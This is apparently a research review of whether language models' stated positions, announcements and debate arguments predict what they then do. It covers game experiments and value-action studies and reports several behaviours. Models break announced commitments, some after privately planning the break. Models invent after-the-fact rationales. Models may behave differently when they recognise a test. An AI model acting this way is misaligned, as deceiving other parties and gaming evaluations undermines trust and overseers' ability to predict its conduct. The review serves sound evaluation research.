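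Some of the reasoning that did mention the announcement is odd. In a fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was assigned an announcement that it would catch no fish, then caught five and explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". It had not chosen the announcement, so it must have invented this strategy afterwards. In another trace, Qwen3-30B argued that catching any fish would violate its promise, yet its recorded action was to catch five. The recorded action comes from a vote over five runs, so the reasoning may belong to a run that was outvoted. Because of such cases, it is risky to assume that a model's stated reasons explain why it kept or broke its word.

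### Announcements that the models wrote

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds, and every round had three stages:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, with the action it intended and what it would say in public.
2. The agents announced their actions in turn, and each could read the announcements before its own.
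3. Each agent read all the announcements and chose its real action in private.

After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and scored one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These scores were inputs to their planning for the next round. The prompts again instructed the models to maximise their payout. When all five agents ran on the same model, they acted against their announcements at the following rates.

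| Game | Temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order expensive and share the cost | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol | Go to the bar while others stay away | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Take more fish than the lake can bear | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Let someone else bear the cost | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
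| Public Goods | Keep tokens and share the pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Save effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

These figures support the view more strongly than the experiment with assigned announcements does. None of the three models kept its announcements at a roughly constant rate across the games, whereas a general tendency to keep one's word would produce one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both broke the fewest announcements in Weakest Link, where honest announcements are credible according to the theory. In that game all five Claude agents chose the highest effort in every round and earned the maximum. Knowing which game one of these models is playing helps a great deal in predicting whether it will do as it announced.

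Shi and colleagues then asked whether the models had planned the breaks. They define a premeditation rate:

premeditation rate = breaks where the announcement already differed from the private plan / all breaks

A break counts as premeditated only if the final action matches the plan. In the diners' game, nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaks were premeditated. It typically planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and then ordered the expensive one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of its breaks were premeditated, so it usually announced what it had planned and then acted differently.

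One could also try to predict the action from the private plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's action matched its plan 99.9% of the time and its announcement 3.3% of the time. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, its action matched the plan 54% of the time and the announcement 71%. The private plan is therefore sometimes a much better predictor than the announcement, but not always. The prompt for the final choice contained both texts, so any influence from either was same-context carry-over. Shi and colleagues point out that the model generated the plan too, and that it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

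Agents often broke fewer of their announcements in later rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, after which the rate stayed between 12% and 28%. Their average payoff stayed at about 2.00 throughout, which means that they ordered the expensive dish nearly every time. The rate fell because they had stopped announcing the cheap dish. An observer who ignored the announcements and always predicted "expensive" would have done about as well in the first round as in the last.

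In Public Goods, each player starts with five tokens, and a token put into the pool returns only 0.30 to the player who gave it, so that player loses 0.70. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 began by breaking nearly every announcement and ended by breaking very few. GPT-5.2's payoffs show that its agents ended up contributing almost nothing and saying so. Claude's payoffs imply that its agents contributed about two tokens each on average in the last round, when they broke only 8% of their announcements. They were doing what they had said, even though it lowered their own payoffs in that round. They may have been protecting their reputation for later rounds, so this is still play in a game, but it is the clearest case in the study of announcements that came to work as commitments. The rate of broken announcements rose in one case, the Volunteer's Dilemma, where GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10%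 to breaking more than 30%.

Llama's behaviour in the diners' game is harder to explain as strategy. Its agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one in almost every round, breaking 98.4% of their announcements. They earned 2.99 each on average, more than the GPT or Claude agents and close to the 3.00 that five cooperative diners can get. But announcing the expensive dish gives the other diners no reason to order the cheap one. In El Farol, too, the Llama agents kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, which earned them nothing. If a move is something a player chooses for its effect on the others, these announcements look like poor moves or not moves at all.

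Breaking their announced commitments didn't reliably benefit the other models either. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0, and everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. All three models averaged less than 0, the score they could have guaranteed by always volunteering. The evidence supports the claim that the setting shapes a model's announcements and actions, but it gives much less support to the claim that the model skilfully chooses its announcements for their effect.

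When Shi and colleagues mixed the models, a lone Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round against their 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 against 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap option when the others announced it, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Its losses grew when it announced last, after reading all their announcements. However, two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned more than the GPT agents did. A model can treat other players' announcements as reliable even when its own barely predict what it will do.

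### Talk that steadies play

If announcements were only noise, removing them would not change how agents play. Lorè and colleagues tested this with four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. In half of the roughly 19,200 pairings, each agent first sent the other a free one-sentence message.

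Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five, all of which had a social or team framing. The steadier play was also more cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and in 72% with them, even though defecting still had the higher payoff.

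This result counts against any version of the view on which messages don't affect behaviour. It doesn't show that the agents kept their word, because Lorè and colleagues measured whether an action repeated the previous one, not whether it matched the message. An agent that promised cooperation every round and defected every round would count as perfectly stable. Much of the average fall in switching also comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched actions more than 90% of the time without messages. The reductions for Gemma and Falcon were 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

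In follow-up experiments, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and swapped the text just before each choice. For Qwen, the partner's real message cut expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. A few irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", cut it by 7.4 points, so part of the effect came from having any text there. When the same sentences appeared as a message from the partner, they increased switching by 8.2 points. Qwen's own public message cut switching by only 4.7 points, and for Gemma and Granite the effect of their own message was close to zero. At least in these replays, Qwen's own message steadied its next action less than its partner's message did. Messages accumulated over a whole game may have a larger effect.

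### Payoffs and principles

All of these announcements concern orders, catches and tokens, and they may not be evidence of how a model would treat a commitment such as not reading private mail. Shi and colleagues told their models to maximise their payout and did not penalise broken announcements. A poker player who bluffs under rules that allow bluffing has not shown that she would lie to her doctor. Similarly, a model that breaks an announcement after being told to maximise its payout may only be following instructions.

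Some of the broken promises were not faults. In one scenario from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model is assigned to announce that it will take two fish, and the others have announced four each. If all three do as announced, they take ten fish and everyone gets nothing. If the model takes one fish instead, the lake survives, the model earns 1 and the others keep their four each. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie that benefits everyone. An honest person would probably also take one fish, and tell the others.

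A debate thesis also differs in content from a diner's announced order, which names one act. The debater claims that a whole class of acts is wrong and gives reasons that don't depend on what anyone earns. Someone who thinks reading a colleague's mail is wrong doesn't usually expect it to become acceptable when the receipts take longer to sort. The games include no claims like this, because their prompts present the payoff as the only thing that matters.

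This doubt has limits, because offices have payoffs too, and they often reach an agent as instructions. A manager who writes "get me those dates as fast as you can" has given the assistant a goal and a temptation, as the rules of the Diner's Dilemma do. If one line about payouts can make a model act differently from what it announced, one line about speed might make it act against its own arguments about privacy. The games show that current models' words and actions can diverge under ordinary prompts, but not how often this happens when someone's privacy is at stake.

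An experiment that combined the two kinds of case could settle more of this. Researchers could let the assistant announce, in its own words, how it will find the travel dates, leave out any instruction to maximise a score, and vary how many hours opening the mailbox would save. They would then compare assistants that had announced restraint with copies that had not been asked to announce anything. If both groups opened the mailbox equally often, however many hours it saved, the announcement would be cheap talk in the full sense. If the assistants that had announced restraint opened it only for a larger saving, the manager could have learned something from their announcements that the payoffs alone did not show.

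## The view that the answer depends on how words and actions are measured

Two researchers could test the same office assistant and report opposite results. The first asks it whether privacy matters more than speed, then describes a colleague's mailbox in a short story and asks what it would do. The second asks about that specific mailbox, then gives the assistant the job of finding the travel dates. The assistant's words might predict its choices badly in the first test and well in the second, even if neither researcher made a mistake. On a third view, a model therefore has a separate consistency score for each way of eliciting what it says and does, rather than a single overall score.

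Most people could accept this as a warning about methods. The stronger claim that no method is more accurate than another is harder to defend, because a manager who wants to know whether the assistant will open a real mailbox has good reason to trust the second test more.

### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the statement and the action match. It is misleading when one answer is very common. If the assistant defends privacy on 90 of 100 questions and respects it in 90 of the 100 matching tasks, we would expect about 82 matches even if its answers are unrelated to its actions.

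Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate we would expect if statements and actions kept their overall frequencies but were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for anything lower.

Suppose a researcher asks the assistant what it should do in each of 100 office tasks, and has it carry out the same tasks in separate sessions. She then repeats both steps with the requests reworded so that the manager sounds hurried. The new wording changes the assistant's statements on 40 tasks and its actions on 40 tasks. These two sets of tasks could overlap completely, partly or not at all.

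| Both change | Only the statement changes | Only the action changes | Neither changes | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20% | −0.67 |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 | 52% | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 1 |

Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 in every row, and we would expect an overlap of 16 if the changes were unrelated. A report that 40% of statements and 40% of actions changed would fit all three rows, so equal totals don't show whether a change in one predicts a change in the other. Experiments that count how many beliefs and how many actions shift after a debate have the same limitation. Even in the last row, a statement could move towards privacy while the action on the same item moves away from it.

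Rank correlation compares two orderings. Spearman's version, for n items without ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a model's statements put five values in one order, and its choices swap the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Because ρ describes the order of the values over many choices, an assistant could put privacy first in both lists and still open the mailbox in a third of the cases where privacy was at stake.

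### Abstract principle or concrete case

A principle such as "assistants must respect privacy" predicts a choice only if it applies to the case, and in most studies the researchers or another language model decide whether it does.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, paired each of 23 general questions, on subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, with several concrete cases. They asked each general question in ten wordings and measured the model's stated preference as the share of answers that favoured a principle. They measured its revealed preference as the share of concrete choices that fitted the principle. GPT-4.1, for example, answered that it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When the prompt put it in control of a car about to hit five pedestrians, it swerved to hit one person instead, but did not swerve if that meant hitting two.

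Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the model's utilitarian principle. But the model had only accepted one death to save five, and someone can accept that and still refuse two deaths. In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. The model then had to choose a partner, first as Peter and then as Kate. It chose the more attractive candidate as Peter and the higher earner as Kate, and it explained Kate's choice by compatibility, without mentioning gender. This result is worrying as evidence of stereotyping, but it is weaker evidence of a gap between words and choices, because the general question was about other people's habits.

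Gu and colleagues also show how much depends on the formula. On fairness, GPT-4.1 moved less than Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general questions and the cases if we average the absolute differences (0.203 against 0.248). It moved more according to Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.367 against 0.091), which for two options is:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here q is the share of general answers that favour the principle, and p is the share of concrete choices that do. A 20-point gap scores 0.08 when q is 50% and p is 70%, but 0.46 when q is 99% and p is 79%. The measure is most sensitive to departures from near-unanimous general answers. Gu and colleagues read GPT's higher divergence as a sign of deeper changes in its internal reasoning, but both measures use the same counts of answers, so neither can show what happens inside the model.

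*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used many more cases. Its 7,392 items combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values such as loyalty and social power. In one task, the model rated its agreement with a value for a given country and topic. In the other, it chose between two model-written descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Shen and colleagues averaged the responses to each task over eight prompts, then classed the result as "agree" or "disagree".

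The seven models' statements and choices conflicted on only 14% to 19% of the items. Shen and colleagues nevertheless report substantial gaps, because they score alignment by F1, and the averages ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. With "disagree" as the answer of interest, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × (items with "disagree" in both tasks) / (2 × (items with "disagree" in both tasks) + mismatches)

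The formula excludes items on which a model agreed in both tasks, which are the large majority. From GPT-4o-mini's 1,144 mismatches and its score of 0.56, we can work out that it disagreed in both tasks on about 740 items and agreed in both on about 5,500. We can use these counts to calculate other scores for the same answers. The counts are approximate because the published F1 scores are averages over groups of items.

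| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 81% |
| F1 with "disagree" as the answer of interest | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| F1 with "agree" as the answer of interest | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Swapping the labels turns a poor score into an excellent one, which strongly supports the third view. Still, kappa doesn't change with the labels, and it separates the models sensibly. GPT-3.5-turbo's 81% agreement is barely above the 78% expected by chance, because the model chose the action expressing the value almost every time, whatever it had said. GPT-4o-mini's statements, by contrast, help predict its choices.

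Some of the mismatches may come from the labelling. Annotators from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the items and judged 88% of the actions correct. In one of the listed mismatches, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life and then chose to criticise members of its own group publicly when it disagreed with them, which many loyal people also do.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured stated values with a 40-item psychology questionnaire. To measure choices, they built ValAct-15k, a set of 15,000 questions drawn from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offers four actions, each written to express a different one of ten basic values. Across the ten values, the Pearson correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people. With only ten values, the difference between these correlations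 means little. When a scenario came up twice, the people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time, so no questionnaire could have predicted their choices perfectly.

The models' choices were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Differences between their questionnaire answers could therefore not predict differences in their choices, because there were almost none. The models may all have picked the best advice. In one post, a separated mother is upset that her former partner wants to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house. The options include proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed and reminding him of the family's traditions, and a model can choose the meeting without rejecting tradition.

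Statements can be less stable than actions. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% on average and scenario choices by 2.5%. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, studied only statements, from three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They asked each model three differently framed questions about one moral situation under one ethical theory, and translated the answers into formal logic to check for contradictions. The share of answer pairs that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the situation. The framings also changed the moral problem slightly, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable. But if the assistant's statements about the mailbox contradict each other under different framings, no action could be consistent with all of them.

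Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, avoided most of the labelling problem by studying an action that consists of writing a word, which nobody has to interpret. They measured how likely nine older models were to use gender-neutral forms such as "congressperson" and singular "they". They still found a gap between words and actions, as the models favoured these forms more when the prompt was explicitly about wording than in plain text.

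### Forced choice or a neutral option

A question with two answers forces a model to take a side even when it has no settled view. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models can decline by answering "equal" or "it depends". They asked 24 models which of two values should take priority, for every pairing of 16 values, including privacy and truthfulness, and ranked the values from the answers. The models also chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the alternative, which gave a second ranking.

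| Neutral answers allowed in statements | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | No | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

The reason is that Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers from both rankings. Models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about values, so the second version keeps only the comparisons in which a model stated a preference, and these predict its choices better. In the third version, many models also gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas. The ranking of their choices then depended on the few dilemmas that were left, which were too few to rank 16 values reliably.

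The relation between consistency and capability also changed with the options. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models were more consistent in the second version (rank correlation 0.58), but there was no significant relation in the first and third versions.

The three versions are not equally good tests of commitment, so this may support the third view less strongly than it appears to. A speaker who answers "it depends" hasn't committed to a position, so it is reasonable to exclude such answers and report how many there were. But by the end of the day the office assistant has either opened the mailbox or left it shut, however undecided it was. Excluding every undecided case from the actions would therefore discard some of the behaviour the manager wants to predict. The assistant could also ask the colleague for the dates, and a good test should offer that option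 and count it as respecting privacy.

Models sometimes decline to take a position even when the prompt rules out neutral replies. In the study by Gu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of their comparison. It did make choices in the concrete cases. A model that states no position can't contradict itself, but its conduct is no easier to predict.

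### Describing a task or doing it

So far, nearly all the "actions" have been answers to questions about imaginary situations. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to calling such answers revealed preferences, because the model faces no consequences and has little reason to think it really controls a trolley. This would be like asking the office assistant, in a story, whether it would open the mailbox.

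A simulated tool call comes closer to real behaviour than a story does. The researcher gives the model a command that appears to open the mailbox but returns invented messages. No one's privacy is violated, yet the model has to produce the same command that would open a real mailbox. It also has to notice the opportunity itself while doing other work, whereas in a story the moral problem is obvious.

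Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then do them. In one experiment, a model picked the shorter or the longer of two versions of a job, such as 5 or 10 temperature conversions. In others, it picked which of two questions to answer, or which of two professional tasks to start. It named its choice on the first line and then began the work. The models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. They also tended to avoid questions to which the asker wouldn't welcome an honest answer. A model could praise honesty in a questionnaire and still avoid these questions whenever it can answer another one instead. The experiment can't show whether any model did, because Wang and colleagues measured the models' choices but didn't separately measure their stated values.

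The way a preference is elicited still affects the results when models perform the task. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models had a bias towards one position strong enough that they would choose the option there about 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues corrected their scores for this. According to them, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models' choices were only moderately coherent. Where a model's choices conflict, a single stated preference can't predict all of them.

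The quality of a model's work is also a measure of its actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an invented competition, telling them what a sponsor would fund if the entry won. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome over the work done for a disfavoured one in 51.2% of the decided pairs, which is no better than chance (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%).

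The judges could recognise better work, since they preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to make an effort. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of its comparisons with work for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in paired choices are not evidence of what motivates a model elsewhere. That seems right, though the result doesn't necessarily show inconsistency, because a model could prefer some causes and still work equally well for others, as a conscientious translator does for clients she dislikes.

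The answer also depends on which behaviour is measured. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared stated preferences with donation advice, refusals and task performance in five models. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the advice and refusals followed the preferences, but the effects on performance were mixed or absent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict behaviour in the final round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

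A model's reported liking for tasks can also match its choices for a mundane reason. In *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong discussion of Zhou and Ackerman's result, one of the two researchers suggests that a model reporting how much it likes a task may in effect be predicting how well it will do. Its words and choices would then agree because both follow its abilities. That agreement could still help a manager decide which jobs to give the model, but it would be little help in predicting whether the assistant will leave the mailbox shut when opening it is easy.

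### The same session or a fresh one

Gu and colleagues advise starting a new chat for every prompt. They warn that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said if the general question and the concrete case appear in the same session. Shen and colleagues also ran their two tasks separately. This is the right precaution for studying dispositions, but it means that these studies measure roughly whether what a model says in one chat matches what it does in another. They can't show how a statement affects the model's behaviour while the statement is still in the context.

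In one part of their work that does bear on that, Mahajan and colleagues wrote each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation, and told it always to follow the higher value. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many moved further away, and the Claude models' choices did so consistently. Earlier work they cite found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so a strict order of 16 may simply be hard to apply.

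A debate transcript might influence the model more than the ranking did. The researchers compiled the ranking from many separate answers, and the model never had to defend it or apply it to a case. A page of argument about one mailbox is much easier to act on. To measure the effect of such a page, a researcher would need to run the same tasks with and without it in the context and compare the scores.

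### When the model recognises the test

Recent models often detect that they are being tested, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model then says or does what the testers seem to want, its score can be too high or too low.

Suppose that in ordinary use the assistant would defend privacy on 60 of 100 items and respect it on the same 60. Its words would predict its actions perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Now a researcher gives it a privacy questionnaire that looks like a test and a set of office tasks that look like ordinary use. The assistant defends privacy on all 100 items in the questionnaire but still respects it on only the usual 60 in the tasks. Agreement falls to 60% and kappa to 0, so the researcher reports that its words don't predict its actions.

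If the tasks also look like a test, the assistant may respect privacy in all 100 of them. Agreement then returns to 100%, even though the same assistant would open the mailbox in 40 of 100 cases in ordinary use. Kappa can't correct for this, because when every statement and every action is the same, chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

Wang and colleagues think their results are less exposed to this problem because their models had to do the work whether or not they suspected a test, and most of the choices had no obviously right answer. The second point doesn't apply to private mail, where most models could guess which behaviour a tester hopes to see. Researchers could make the tasks look like ordinary work and check whether the assistant behaves differently in runs where its reasoning mentions a test. That check would miss models that recognise a test without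 mentioning it.

### What studies without a dialogue can tell us

None of the main studies of stated and revealed preferences contains a dialogue. No model in these studies argued against an opponent, criticised its own plan or told anyone what it would do.

| Study | What the model stated | What counted as its action |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Agreement with a value in a given country and topic | Choice between two descriptions of behaviour |
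| Gu and colleagues | Yes-or-no or two-way answer to a general question | Choice in an imaginary case |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Priority between two values | Choice in a written dilemma |
| Huang and colleagues | Answers to a values questionnaire | Choice among four responses to a Reddit post |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing apart from the choice itself | Choice of a task, followed by work on it |
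| Zhou and Ackerman | Choice between two outcomes | Quality of written work |

Shen and colleagues list the lack of dialogue among their study's limitations. The stated preferences in these studies differ from commitments in a dialogue because nobody could ask the model for its reasons and it had no occasion to retract anything. The studies therefore can't show whether defending a position makes a model more likely to act on it.

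They do bear on the view that positions reveal a lasting disposition. If the same disposition shows in a model's plain answers, those answers suggest how strong a link to expect in a fresh session. That link is modest, and stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Debate could strengthen it. In the study by Mahajan and colleagues, statements predicted choices better once the models could decline to take a side, and an opponent's objections might have a similar effect by getting a debater to withdraw positions it holds only weakly. A judge could just as easily weaken the link, since models choose sides to suit the judge.

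An experiment on debate therefore needs the answer to a plain question as its baseline. Before the debate, researchers can ask the assistant in a separate session whether it should read a colleague's mail to find some travel dates. If its one-line answer predicts what it does with the mailbox as accurately as its position at the end of a long debate does, the debate was not needed to make the prediction.

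## Whether arguing for a position changes what a model does next

A debate might change what the office assistant does while the transcript is still in its context, even if the manager learns nothing new about the assistant from it. Ten pages of argument about private mail, placed above the request for the travel dates, could make the assistant more reluctant to open the mailbox, or less reluctant, since half of those pages are the opponent's speeches.

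### Ten rounds with an opponent

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured what models said and did before and after a discussion. Starting with an empty context, they asked a model for its position and separately measured its behaviour in a related case. The model then argued with a model from another family for ten rounds, and they repeated both measurements with the discussion still in the context.

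The items were 30 requests that test a model's safety rules and 30 moral dilemmas, each run three times. Geng and colleagues picked safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and dilemmas on which the models took opposite positions. In one dilemma, street artists want to stage a loud performance against surveillance, but a backlog has held up their sound and projection permits. The researchers measured a model's position by asking whether the city should let the artists go ahead, and its behaviour by asking what it would decide as a city official.

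| Model | Stated positions that changed after debate | Behaviours that changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that the changes in behaviour align with the changes in stated belief, but in the body of the paper they call the two partly misaligned, which fits the table better. Claude changed its behaviour much more often than its stated position, while the other three models did the opposite. We can't tell from totals like these whether the same items changed in both columns.

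The prompt told each model that the other would begin with an opposing view, so each presumably opened by defending its own answer. There were only two answers, so a model that changed its position adopted its opponent's. If GPT-5 did open by defending its own answer, predictions of its later answers based on its opening speeches would have been wrong more often than right. Predictions based on what it still maintained at the end might have done better.

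The behaviour column also needs caution. Geng and colleagues measured behaviour in two ways, by asking a model what it would do and by giving it simulated tools. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which position the behaviour expressed. Their published example for the dilemmas, the city official's decision, is an answer about an imaginary case. The official had three options (allow the performance, scale it down or halt it), but the judge had only two labels. The model allowed the performance with a decibel cap, fixed projection angles and a long list of other conditions. The judge counted this as support for the artists, though a slightly stricter list might have received the opposite label.

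The tool example comes from another part of the study, in which models read political books. A model at a simulated border checkpoint denied entry to a traveller with missing documents, and the judge recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an officer who wants looser controls might also turn away the same traveller, because the current rules require it.

Behaviour also seemed to change later than stated positions. Geng and colleagues tested one-sided persuasion, in which one model tried to persuade another, in conversations of two to ten rounds. Stated positions shifted early, while behaviour shifted more in longer conversations. An assistant might therefore concede in the second round that reading mail is acceptable, but still not open the mailbox for a while. It is less clear whether the same delay occurs in a two-sided debate.

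Other results from the persuasion runs make the behaviour figures harder to interpret. The persuading model used one of five techniques, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5's stated positions changed 72.7% of the time when the persuader gave facts and 60.8% when it appealed to values. But the behaviour of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed between 36.7% and 43.9% of the time in every condition, including debate, and technique had no significant effect on it (p = 0.98). If the arguments were changing behaviour, we might expect more persuasive arguments to change it more often. The rate could also be about 40% in every condition because these models often give a different answer when they face the same hard dilemma twice.

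The growth over longer conversations suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Still, the comparison lacks a run in which nothing happens between the two questions. After doing web research on political books, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions on political survey questions and 9.9% of its behaviours, so its answers there must have been fairly steady. We can't assume the same of its answers to the dilemmas, which the researchers selected because models disagree about them.

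### Answers that change without an argument

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran the missing comparison on multiple-choice exam questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question separately. When the copies disagreed, each started from its first answer and answered again under several conditions. In one condition it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in a third it also saw their reasoning.

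Reconsidering alone changed 37.0% of the answers. Seeing the other copies' answers raised this to 46.8%, and seeing their reasoning raised it to 50.6%. Most of the change would therefore have happened without a debate, but a researcher who had run only the last condition might have reported that debate changes half of all answers.

Crediting the peers with the roughly ten-point difference between 37.0 and 46.8 would oversimplify the individual answers.

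| | Kept after seeing peers' answers | Changed after seeing peers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept when reconsidering alone | 2,183 | 1,094 |
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 581 | 1,342 |

If the peers' answers had no effect, both conditions would amount to asking again, and the 1,094 and the 581 should have been about equal. The surplus of 513 accounts for the ten points. The peers may have influenced more than 513 answers, since they could have persuaded some copies to change their answers and others to keep them. Hao and colleagues count 960 of the 1,094 as conformity, because the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and then adopted one that a peer had given. Those 960 are 29.3% of the answers that copies kept when they reconsidered alone. Some of them would probably have changed if the copy had reconsidered alone a second time, so the percentage is best read as an upper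 estimate.

The baseline depends on the wording of the prompt and on the model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt simply told it to answer again and 16.7% when it told the model to reconsider. On exam questions where copies of the same model had disagreed, reconsidering alone changed 11.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.1% of Qwen3-Plus's. Each experiment therefore needs its own control with the same model and the same items.

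### Essays on request

An experiment can also handle this problem by comparing groups that differ only in what the model argued. Psychologists have long done this with people in induced-compliance experiments, where a participant writes an essay against their own view and then reports their attitude. People often move towards the position they defended, and the shift is larger, or occurs only, when they believe they chose to write the essay.

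In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) repeated this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. After each essay, they told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore what it had just written. The model then rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision, each on a seven-point scale.

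The favourable essays raised the ratings and the hostile essays lowered them, with shifts from the control of 2.16 and 1.80 in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups). Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than those in people. Part of the reason may be that 50 runs of one model probably vary less than 50 people do, and a smaller spread makes d larger for the same change in ratings.

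The second study had 900 runs and varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half of the runs that asked for an essay on Putin, the prompt required a particular kind. In the other half, it said GPT-4o could choose freely, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean, were as follows.

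| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the matching control group, writing a favourable essay raised the model's ratings by 0.95 when it had no choice and by 1.24 when it appeared to have one. Writing a hostile essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. About three-quarters of the shift therefore occurred even when the model was simply following an order, and the appearance of choice added the rest. To check whether the freely chosen essays were just better written, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays on Putin. The effect of choice remained after they adjusted for Claude 3.5's ratings.

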